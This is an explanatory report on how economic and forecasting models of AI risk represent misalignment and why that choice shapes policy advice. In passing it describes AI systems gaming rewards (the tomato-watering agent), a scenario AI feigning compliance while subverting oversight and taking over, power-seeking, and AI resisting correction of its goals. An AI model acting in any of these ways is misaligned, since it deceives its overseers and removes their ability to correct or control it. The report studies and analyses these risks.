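# How quantitative AI risk models represent misalignment, and which policy conclusions depend on it

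## What misalignment means and how a model can represent it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers, or humanity, want. Many researchers fear that a misaligned system capable enough to escape human control could cause human extinction. In recent years, economists, philosophers and forecasters have built mathematical models of this risk to work out whether society should pause AI development, speed it up, spend more on safety or test systems longer before release. Some modellers represent misalignment as a single probability, others as a yearly rate or a level of risk that spending can reduce, and some leave it out. Their recommendations differ widely, and part of the difference comes from this choice rather than from measurements of AI.

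### Misalignment

Known cases of misalignment are mostly small, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects several. In one, researchers chose the wrong reward. They rewarded an agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In another, the reward was fine but the agent learned the wrong goal. After training to open chests with keys, it came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests.

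Some philosophers whom Thorstad quotes define misalignment by a system's goals, others by its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it by behaviour, as a propensity to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a much stricter standard and call an AI aligned only if its goals are compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind. A chatbot that gives few unwanted answers could count as aligned under the report's definition but not under theirs.

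Some of the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also objected to the word "goal", holding that AI systems have no true goals and that any harm comes from human values imprinted on them. Another respondent counted any harmful action outside human intention as the pursuit of a goal. The models are compatible with this looser definition. Growiec and Prettner's model, for instance, requires only a conflict of objectives over things like energy, not hostility or consciousness.

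The degree of misalignment matters more for the mathematics. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The catastrophic scenarios require far more severe misalignment, such as a system that gives much too little weight to human disempowerment, and Thorstad argues that no existing example comes close to showing misalignment this severe. A modeller who assigns a probability to "the AI is misaligned" therefore has to specify how misaligned. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) treats misalignment as a quantity rather than a yes-or-no property, measuring it as the computing capacity that a firm's AI agents divert from the work their owners intended.

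Misalignment is also different from harm. A misaligned system may do no damage. An aligned system can cause an accident, so a bad outcome does not by itself establish misalignment, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues. Several models nevertheless combine the two. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, treats that danger as misalignment, and assumes it rises with capability. This is convenient, but the model cannot separately represent a system that is misaligned and safely contained.

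### Existential catastrophe and p(doom)

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Because the loss must be permanent, a terrible disaster from which humanity recovers does not qualify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a slow change in institutions could qualify without any single disaster if it permanently ended human agency.

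P(doom) is the probability that someone assigns to such a catastrophe from AI, usually by some date. Published figures range from roughly zero to nearly 100%. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. People also use the term for different events. Growiec and Prettner observe that it typically refers to extinction within this century, while their own formula also counts permanent disempowerment. A figure means little without a stated event and period, since 10% by 2045 is a different belief from 10% ever.

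### Four families of model

Takeoff models forecast how fast AI will improve. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating some work to automating nearly all of it, or to far exceeding human ability. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research, and estimates dates for milestones such as the full automation of coding. Its developers say that only some of the inputs are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

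Probability decompositions break p(doom) into steps and multiply their probabilities. The best known, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has six claims. The first is that it will be feasible to build powerful, goal-directed AI by 2070, and the last is that humanity's disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

Economic growth models include both the benefits of AI and its risk. A "planner", an imaginary decision-maker acting for everyone, chooses how much AI to use or how much to spend on safety, and weighs higher consumption against the chance of losing everything. The standard example is *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). Pinter's model is also in this group, but there firms and AI agents make the choices, and market prices connect them.

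Integrated assessment models combine a technical model of AI development with a model of the economy and policy choices. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has three parts, which model how investment becomes computing power, how computing power automates tasks, and how automation produces output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

Some models fit partly in more than one family. Bostrom (2026) asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when to launch a superintelligent system. He counts years of life instead of economic growth, but his reasoning is close to that of the growth models. Gan puts the kind of regulator economists model into a takeoff scenario.

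### Six representations

The family does not settle how a model holds misalignment. Growth models alone use several of the forms below.

- *Absent.* The equations have no term for it. The planner in GATE maximises the discounted value of consumption, and nothing in the three parts allows AI to bring that consumption to an end.
- *A probability.* Society incurs the risk once, for example at launch. The probability may be one link in a chain, as in Growiec and Prettner, or it may fall the longer society waits, as in Bostrom.
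- *An adjustable level.* The probability depends on something that someone controls. In Jones's 2025 model it falls with spending on safety; in Pinter's it rises with the capacity that AI agents divert.
- *A rate.* The risk recurs for as long as some condition lasts. Jones's 2023 model has a constant risk for every year of AI use, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner tie the risk to the level of technology or to the speed of its advance.
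- *A threshold.* Safety work has to reach a certain amount by a certain date. Gan derives such a minimum from a cap on monthly danger combined with a deadline for development.
- *An unknown fact.* The technology is dangerous or it is not, and society finds out by using or testing it. Gan points to work by Acemoglu and Lensman and by Gans on adopting a technology while learning about its harms.

State risk depends on the level of technology a society has reached, while transition risk comes from the step to a new technology. According to Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), "transition risk" is Toby Ord's term for what Bostrom had earlier called "step risk". Gan uses "step risk".

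### From a probability to a rate and back

Comparing a one-time risk with a recurring one takes a conversion. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of surviving the period is

S = e^(-X)

so the probability of catastrophe is 1 - e^(-X). The exponential is there because each year's danger applies only to the worlds that have survived until then. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives X = 0.12, and the chance of catastrophe is about 11%, slightly less than the sum of the months.

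If p(doom) is 10% over 20 years, survival is 0.9 and X = -ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is a hazard rate of about 0.53% a year. If the same rate continues for 100 years, X grows to about 0.527, survival falls to 0.59, and the risk is 41%. Compounding the 20-year survival over five periods gives the same result, since 0.9^5 is about 0.59.

A one-time risk of 10% is still 10% after a century, but a constant annual risk that adds up to 10% over the first 20 years reaches about 41% after a century and approaches certainty if the rate never changes. More generally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that long-run survival is possible only if X, the hazard rate summed over all time, is finite, which means, roughly, that the world must keep getting safer.

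Dividing the probability by the number of years gives nearly the right rate for small risks (0.5% instead of 0.53%), but a much too low rate for large ones. The AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan adopts, has a 75% chance of catastrophe over an 18-month takeoff. Simple division gives 4.2% a month, while the correct average hazard is 7.7% a month.

### Why agreement on p(doom) settles so little

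Two modellers can agree on every published estimate and still give a government opposite advice. Suppose both put p(doom) at 10% over the next 20 years, but one treats it as a one-time risk at launch and the other as a 0.53% risk in each year that advanced systems run. If the government proposes to launch the systems now and switch them off after ten years, the risk stays at 10% in the first model, because all of it comes from the launch, but falls to about 5% in the second.

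Scenarios with nearly the same p(doom) can also differ in what a policy would give up. Growiec and Prettner reach a p(doom) of 19% by giving even odds to each of four steps: transformative AI arrives, it takes over key decisions, it is misaligned, and, if it starts out aligned, it later resists correction. They reach 20% with AI certain to arrive but only 30% likely to take over. Both figures are illustrations, not estimates. Preventing AI from ever arriving would remove almost the same risk in both cases, but it would also give up the chance of a good outcome from AI, which is about 31% in the first case and about 80% in the second.

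### Structure, parameters and values

A model's policy conclusions depend on three kinds of input, which call for different kinds of argument. Structural choices set the form of the equation, including what the risk depends on and how. Parameters are numbers in the equation that evidence could in principle correct. Value assumptions set how much an outcome matters, which no experiment on an AI system will settle.

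Jones's 2025 model contains all three. It gives the probability of extinction as

δ(x) = (1 - φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(-αNx)

where N people each spend x on safety, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and α is the effectiveness of spending. The structural choice is that money lowers the risk smoothly, with diminishing returns, down to a floor that no budget can reach below. The baseline parameters include δ₀ = 1% and φ = 0.5. The value assumptions include the degree of risk aversion, the rate of discounting and a weight of zero on future generations. Jones lists parameters and values together in one table, and one entry is hard to place. The value of a remaining life, 180 times a year's consumption, comes from the $10 million that US policymakers commonly use. That makes it an observed fact about policy and a moral judgement at once.

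A model's parameters may be unmeasured. In the 2023 paper, Jones describes the two hazard rates, 1% and 2% a year, as "completely made up" and uses them to show how strongly the answer depends on the hazard rate. Gan says nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

A structural choice is easier to miss than a made-up number, which a reader can see and change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, observe that a growing literature studies the trade-off in settings where stagnation is perfectly safe. In such a model, no parameter value can make stagnation dangerous, so the model cannot support speeding up on safety grounds.

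### Risk aversion and discounting

Risk aversion, written γ, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit.

Suppose an AI would permanently multiply a person's consumption by ten, at some one-time risk of death. Suppose also that a year of their life is worth six times what they consume in it, which is Jones's 2023 figure for the average American. If γ = 1, their yearly wellbeing would rise from 6 to 8.3, and they should accept any risk up to 28%. If γ = 2 and the AI is the same, their wellbeing would rise only to 6.9, and they should accept at most 13%. Even unlimited consumption would raise that limit only to about 14%.

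The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a model reduces the weight of future welfare. At 3% a year, welfare 20 years away counts for about 55% of welfare today, and welfare a century away for about 5%. At 1%, close to Jones's 2025 choice, welfare a century away counts for 37%. Modellers also choose whose welfare to count. Bostrom considers only people already alive, some of whom would die of ordinary causes during a delay. Counting all possible future generations would make existential risk the central concern.

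How much a value assumption matters depends on the rest of the model. In the simple version of Jones's 2023 model, the discount rate cancels out because growth and danger arrive at the same time and discounting scales both equally. In Bostrom's model, the discount rate affects when it is best to launch. If a successful launch only lengthens life, heavier discounting favours launching later, since the added centuries count for less. But if the launch would also make life much better, heavier discounting can favour launching earlier.

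## Where misalignment sits in takeoff and integrated assessment models

Takeoff models produce dates, and integrated assessment models produce paths of investment and growth. People use both to argue about how fast AI development should go, although neither produces a probability of catastrophe. Most of these models have no term for misalignment in their equations. When misalignment does appear, the modellers have usually added it afterwards, as an adjustment or a narrative.

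### From computing power to automated research

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson built a framework that later modellers have extended or reacted against. He starts from the moment when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and asks how long it would then take to reach 100%. His unit is effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms, so the same chips count double if algorithms become twice as efficient.

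The framework is a loop:

1. Investment buys chips, and research improves both chips and algorithms, so effective compute rises.
2. With more effective compute, developers can train AI that does a larger share of tasks. Davidson took the amount needed for full automation from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated it by comparison with the human brain.
3. Some of those tasks are AI research, so AI labour adds to the work of human researchers.
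4. The extra research improves chips and algorithms further, which leads back to the first step.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly research effort grows and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Epoch AI writes this as

g = θ S^(-φ) I^λ

where g is the growth rate of software efficiency S, I is the research input, λ measures how much extra research helps, φ measures how fast ideas get harder, and θ is a constant that fits the formula to current growth. If AI makes research input grow in proportion to S, then g is proportional to S^(λ-φ). Progress accelerates when λ is larger than φ and slows down when it is smaller.

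In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson models capabilities as rising continuously with training compute, but takeoff can still be fast. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. His original settings put artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost everything) in 2040. The AI Futures Project notes that compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and that the same model with updated data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

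The quantities in this loop are money, computation, tasks and time. The length of takeoff may greatly affect whether people can align the resulting systems, but calculating it requires no assumption about those systems' goals.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project uses trends in what AI systems can do instead of the comparison with the brain. Its December 2025 model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, until an "Automated Coder" can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research on AI, and the model estimates how fast AI improves from there.

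The speed of that last stage depends on b, the ratio of the time each doubling of research speed takes to the time the previous one took. If b is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 0.7 years and the third 0.49, and infinitely many doublings would take 1/(1 - 0.7), or about 3.3 years. Physical limits would stop the process before then. If b is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and reaching superintelligence takes more computing power. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, improvements in taste alone gave a median b of about 1.2 in the December version, but b was below 1 in 38% of AI Futures Project simulations.

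In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project added new ways to date the Automated Coder. The forecasters' favourite uses uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles every d months:

U(t) - 1 = (U₀ - 1) × 2^(t/d)

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that present uplift is 2, that its excess over one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If present uplift were only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, it would take about 44 months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

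This model has no separate variable for misalignment. In the mid-2026 update, one forecaster lists it among the factors the model omits and suggests that "epistemics and alignment" could become the bottleneck for automated coding. Current uplift already reflects these problems because engineers gain less from an AI whose work they cannot trust. But the uplift trend could slow if technical skill improves faster than trustworthiness.

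In that argument, more misalignment delays the Automated Coder and leaves more time to prepare, whereas in a risk model it makes the Automated Coder's arrival more dangerous. Both effects could be real, but a takeoff model of this kind can represent only the first.

The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The forecasters adopted this condition explicitly in 2026 because they thought a conditional forecast would be more informative than a guess about politics. The newest version simulates the leading AI model's training run, so a government could use it to estimate how many months a cut in computing power would delay each milestone. The government would need another model to estimate how much that delay would reduce risk.

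METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also forecasts AI progress but not the danger it poses. The model is much simpler than the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The author suspects that existing trends will lead to extremely powerful AI even without the full coding automation and superhuman research taste behind the AI Futures Project's fast timelines.

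### One forecast with two endings

The AI Futures Project does write about misalignment at length in its scenarios. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain through several generations of AI, each more capable and harder to supervise than the last. The fourth, Agent-4, appears to comply while it begins to subvert its developers' oversight and prepares to shape its successor. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on, and AI takes over and kills humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and builds systems it can oversee.

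The takeoff calculation behind AI 2027 gives the same result whether Agent-4 is aligned or misaligned. For each gap between two capability milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need on their own and how much AI would speed up the work. Dividing the first number by the second gives roughly the calendar time. The scenario's endings diverge because of a decision OpenBrain makes in the story, and the calculation assigns no probability to that decision.

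In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. This supports the scenario's account of speed, but it provides little evidence on whether a system like Agent-4 would turn against its developers, because the scenario's two endings share the same history up to the split.

The sequel, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, recommends that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, the slower decade would give time to solve alignment, distribute AI's benefits and avoid concentrating power in a few hands. Alignment is thus a task with a deadline. A takeoff model can help estimate what restrictions would produce a ten-year delay, but whether ten years is enough depends on how fast alignment research advances, which the takeoff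 equations do not cover.

### GATE and the planner's $25 trillion

Epoch AI's GATE combines a loop much like Davidson's with a model of the whole economy. In its first module, investment pays for chips and for hardware and software research. Costs rise steeply if the planner expands the stock of chips quickly, because factories and supply chains take time to build.

The second module converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. Epoch AI sets the requirement for full automation at 10^36.5 operations, compared with 5 × 10^25 for the largest training run at the start of 2025. Above a threshold, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same share of tasks.

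In the third module, AI and human workers supply labour, which combines with capital to produce output. Tasks complement each other, so the tasks that only people can do limit how much automating the others raises output. At Epoch AI's default setting, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would raise effective labour only about threefold if human workers stayed in their present jobs. Unlimited AI labour on 90% of tasks would raise it about 35-fold.

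A planner decides how much of each year's output to consume and how much to invest, and divides compute between training AI and running it. The aim is to maximise

∫ e^(-(β - n)t) × (c^(1-γ) - 1)/(1 - γ) dt

where c is the consumption of a representative household, n is population growth, β is the discount rate and γ is risk aversion. The defaults are 0.25% for n, 5% for β and 1.45 for γ. Investing in AI reduces consumption now and raises it later through automation. A computer searches for the path with the highest total.

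Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report an optimal AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025, about a quarter of world output. They compare this with the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate project. They argue that automating sooner is very valuable because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI under full automation. In their default simulation, economic growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks.

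Potlogea and Ho consider the model's 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely and describe their conclusions as qualitative. But one of those conclusions is that the world may be investing too little in AI, and the model's omission of catastrophe matters for that conclusion.

### How GATE handles danger

The *GATE* paper discusses seven structural limitations of the model, including that it leaves out data constraints, competition between firms and technical progress outside AI. The paper does not list the omission of catastrophe among them, and no parameter in Epoch AI's documentation represents danger. Potlogea and Ho come closest to acknowledging this omission when they say, in parentheses, that the case for more investment has to be weighed against AI's negative externalities, meaning harms to people other than the investors.

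GATE has an option to make the planner uncertain about how many tasks AI can automate. For example, the planner might start with a 50% belief that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks, and abandon that belief once AI passes 30%. Adding this uncertainty, together with a correction for research benefits that investors cannot capture, lowers initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. The planner can account for the risk that AI automates less than hoped, but not for the risk that highly capable AI causes a catastrophe.

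GATE's optional externalities are also all benefits, such as research that helps other firms, and they lead investors to spend too little. The model includes one physical danger, waste heat from computation, but only as a limit on how much computing the world can do in a year. The heat never directly reduces anyone's welfare.

Users can test some policies, such as capping the size of training runs or taxing hardware. But in the default version the planner already chooses the path with the highest welfare, so a cap can only lower welfare or leave it unchanged, whatever parameters the user sets. These tests therefore cannot show any benefit from regulation.

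Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE, called the planner a reasonable place to start but noted that it limits policy analysis. He thought it very important to add taxes or subsidies on investment. Adding them would show how people respond to a tax, but setting the right tax on dangerous development would also require an estimate of the danger.

### What a risk term would change

Omitting a risk has the same effect on the planner's choices as setting it to zero. How much this matters depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose the world faced a hazard rate of 0.53% a year, or a cumulative risk of 10% over 20 years, regardless of what it did about AI. The planner would then discount the future at about 5.5% a year instead of 5%, so welfare 20 years away would count for 33% as much as welfare today instead of 37%. Investment would probably fall somewhat, but the basic case for investing would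 still hold.

A risk that AI itself creates is different because the planner can avoid it by building less AI or building it later. GATE's formula cannot handle such a choice because it includes no value for being alive. It assigns zero wellbeing to a household that consumes exactly one unit, whether that unit is a dollar or a year's income. This doesn't matter while everyone survives, because adding a constant to every year's wellbeing changes no decision. But when a decision affects survival, the constant determines how bad extinction is. Adding misalignment to GATE would require both a probability of catastrophe and a value of life.

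Jones's 2023 value for a year of life, six times yearly consumption, can fill the gap. Suppose full automation raises consumption tenfold, as in the earlier risk-aversion example. At GATE's γ of 1.45, yearly wellbeing rises from 6 to 7.4, and the planner should accept a one-time extinction risk of at most 19%. Even unlimited consumption would raise that limit only to 27%. A planner who believed the risk was 30% would therefore refuse to build this AI, yet GATE's optimal investment for 2025 would still be $25 trillion.

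Much smaller risks can affect the timing. In the same example, automating a year earlier means one more year at a wellbeing of 7.4 instead of 6. At a discount rate of 5%, that gain is worth slightly less than 1% of the discounted future. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by about one percentage point. Whether safety research could achieve that in a year is an empirical question, which matters only if the planner sees some risk.

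### The comparison with climate models

The term "integrated assessment model" comes from climate economics, where the best-known example is DICE, developed by the economist William Nordhaus. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. The last link is the damage function. In the 2016 version, the share of output lost is

D = 0.00236 × T²

where T is warming in degrees Celsius. Three degrees of warming costs 2.1% of world output, and six degrees costs 8.5%. The planner weighs these losses against the cost of cutting emissions. Without the damage function, the planner would have practically no reason to cut emissions, and the best carbon tax would be about zero.

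GATE resembles DICE without its damage function. The obvious fix would be to add one, so that some share of output is lost as AI becomes more capable.

This could work well for mild misalignment. If AI agents divert part of a firm's computing capacity, as in Pinter's model, the loss is a share of output. But a modeller who entered a 10% risk of extinction as a 10% loss of output would greatly understate the harm. For the household in the example above, whose consumption has grown tenfold, a certain loss of 10% of consumption lowers its wellbeing by only 0.04 units a year, because it is already rich. A 10% chance of extinction lowers its expected wellbeing by 0.74 units a year, about 19 times as much. Models therefore have to represent extinction through the probability that the household survives.

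There is also better evidence for estimating climate damage than for estimating damage from AI. Scientists can measure warming and observe some of its effects on crops, health and productivity, so the lower part of a climate damage function is based on data. The upper part is guesswork. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed an alternative function in which six degrees of warming would destroy half of world output instead of 8.5%. For AI catastrophe, the whole curve is guesswork, because known cases of misalignment are mild and there is no agreed scale, comparable to temperature, for extrapolating from them.

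DICE and *GATE* also differ in what drives growth. In DICE, most growth comes from productivity gains that continue regardless of emissions, so a planner can cut emissions and still expect a much richer world. In *GATE*, productivity outside AI is constant, so consumption per person would eventually level off without further AI progress. Adding a catastrophe term to *GATE* and changing nothing else would therefore overstate how much consumption is lost by slowing AI down.

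### Why modellers leave misalignment out

The AI Futures Project keeps alignment out of its model mainly because the model is meant to forecast when capabilities could arrive. Readers can combine those dates with their own beliefs about alignment, and people who disagree about p(doom) can discuss the same timeline.

Neither the GATE paper's limitations section nor the documentation explains why the model omits catastrophe, but some of the reasons given for other simplifications would apply here too. The planner's problem is already too complex to solve by hand, and Epoch AI warns that the numerical search becomes unreliable for some parameter values. The documentation also says that GATE focuses mainly on the period before full automation, and warns that its predictions are poor near full automation and afterwards. Many of the feared scenarios involve systems that exceed human abilities,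 so the model becomes unreliable at about the point where those scenarios begin.

That defence works for the growth forecasts but not for the investment results. The planner maximises an integral that runs to infinity, and gives up a quarter of world output at the start for the consumption that automation will bring later. Much of that consumption comes in the years that GATE models poorly, and the $25 trillion investment depends on humanity surviving to enjoy it.

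Lack of data is another possible reason, since nobody has measured the hazard of advanced AI and an invented number could dominate the results. But GATE already contains numbers that are close to guesses. Epoch AI's range for the computation needed for full automation runs from 10^33 to 10^41 operations, and its range for the maximum possible improvement in software runs from a factor of 100 to a factor of a trillion. Epoch AI calls the software parameter "highly speculative" in the documentation but includes it anyway, with a default that users can change. A hazard parameter could work the same way, with zero as an option.

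A model without catastrophe is still useful, because weighing AI's benefits against its risks requires an estimate of how much AI would add to human welfare if nothing went terribly wrong. *GATE* suggests that the benefits could be very large, with growth at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year while automation is under way. Readers can use this estimate for the benefit side of the calculation, but it would be a mistake to treat the planner's optimum as advice on how much to invest, because that also depends on the risks.

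### Models that do include it

Few models include misalignment in the dynamics of AI development. One that does is EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, which includes "greedy" patterns that arise during development, expand their own influence and end up dominating a system's behaviour. Developers can't observe these patterns well. EleutherAI describes the model as one of selection, in which whatever is good at gaining influence becomes more common.

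To see how selection works, suppose greedy patterns begin with 1% of the influence in a system, and the ratio of their influence to everyone else's grows by 10% a month. After four years they would hold about half of the influence. If oversight cut the growth to 5% a month, reaching half would take almost eight years. Misalignment in such a model changes over time, and the people in charge can slow its growth without knowing exactly how large it is. GATE can't represent this behaviour because it assumes that more capable AI always means more useful labour.

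EleutherAI's model addresses whether AI remains governable but not what governing it would be worth to the economy. Economists have mostly started with the second question. Jones, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner, model a planner who values survival and faces a possible catastrophe, but they use a few equations in place of GATE's detailed account of chips, algorithms and tasks. A model that combined GATE's account of AI progress with their treatment of survival could show how much of the $25 trillion a cautious planner would still spend, but there seems to be no such model yet.

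## Misalignment as a link in a chain of probabilities

The planner in GATE has an infinite horizon, and no catastrophe occurs. A probability decomposition starts from a catastrophe, and the modeller estimates the probability of each step towards it, given that the earlier steps have happened. This approach leaves out growth and investment and treats misalignment as an event with its own probability.

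### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; they make plans and carry them out; and they base those plans on a reasonably accurate model of what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Every premise of the report's argument concerns the period up to 2070.

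| Premise, given the ones above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
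| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Misalignment enters in the third and fourth premises, but neither gives the probability that a particular system is misaligned. The third is that systems that avoid unintended power-seeking will be much harder to build than systems that seek power but are still attractive to deploy. Carlsmith expects full alignment to be very hard to achieve, but the premise only requires that a system never seek power on the inputs it actually receives, and developers can make this easier by limiting its abilities and the environments it operates in. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems unless systems actively deceive their testers. He therefore assigns the premise a probability of only 40%.

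He asks readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall probability to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the premises. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping his original figures for the other four gives 9.9%, so a revision of that size doesn't require a change of view about alignment.

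Because the chain multiplies the probabilities of its premises, halving any one probability halves the total. The formula alone is therefore no reason to prefer alignment research to, say, rules on deployment. That choice depends on how much each measure would lower the probability of the premise it targets, and how much it would cost.

### A chain with a branch

Growiec and Prettner use fewer steps but allow two routes to the same end:

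p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 - p₃) × p₄)

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂ is the probability that, if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- p₃ is the probability that an AI that has taken over is misaligned from the start.
- p₄ is the probability that an AI whose goals start out aligned is not corrigible, meaning that it fails to correct those goals when they later turn out to be wrong.

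The last term covers cases such as an AI that pursues growth on humanity's behalf, causes severe climate change by doing so, and resists any change of course.

With every term at 0.5, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and 0.25 × 0.75 gives the 19% mentioned earlier. Halving p₃ lowers the bracket only to 0.625 and the total to 16%, because some of the systems that no longer start out misaligned go wrong later. Halving p₂ halves the total, to 9%. If the AI were certain to start out aligned, the risk would still be 12.5%.

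Preventing takeover is not necessarily the better policy, because in this model a growth explosion that benefits people also requires a takeover, by an AI that is both aligned and corrigible. With every term at 0.5, that outcome has a probability of 6%. Halving p₃ raises it to 9%, while halving p₂ cuts it to 3%. Growiec and Prettner weigh the outcomes in a separate welfare calculation, which supports heavy spending on safety.

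They also tabulate nine illustrative scenarios. Here are six of them, with the effect of the same two changes. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | p₃ halved | p₂ halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances Are Slim | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 85% | 81% | 42% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 43% | 24% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 17% | 10% |
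| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 12% | 8% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | 0.29% | 0.19% |

Alignment work aimed only at the starting goals lowers estimated risk least for the pessimist in the top row, who expects nearly every initially aligned system to go wrong later. If p₃ and p₄ were both halved, the 85% would drop to 60%.

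The original table pairs each scenario with a person or group whose published p(doom) is similar. For example, Geoffrey Hinton appears beside "Aligned ASI Possible" and Yoshua Bengio beside "Radically Agnostic". Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the four inputs. They chose the values themselves and warn readers not to attribute them to anyone named in the table.

The 48% in the second row would be the same if p₃ were 0.76 and p₄ were zero, but halving p₃ would then reduce the risk to 24% instead of 43%. So we can infer very little from a person's overall p(doom) about how much they should expect alignment research to reduce the risk.

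### Many steps and low answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of AI catastrophe, has long argued that chains like these produce low numbers almost automatically. In a comment on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he called Carlsmith's 5% a "Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate". The alleged fallacy is to split a claim into many steps, give each a moderate probability because extreme ones feel overconfident, and then take the small product seriously.

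Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, illustrates the complaint with numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. If people assign roughly even odds to each of n steps, their final estimate will be near 1 in 2^n whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Soares notes that Carlsmith's estimate of 5% falls between the two, and worries that it reflects the method more than the evidence.

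Carlsmith replied that some claims really are conjunctive. Being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, requires several separate unlikely events, so an estimate should multiply their probabilities. Compressing an argument into one or two steps can hide this. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe needs at least three claims: that the systems arrive, that aligning them is hard, and that people fail to cope. His own three-step version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also comes to about 5%, though he concedes that he was already used to thinking in six steps when he made it.

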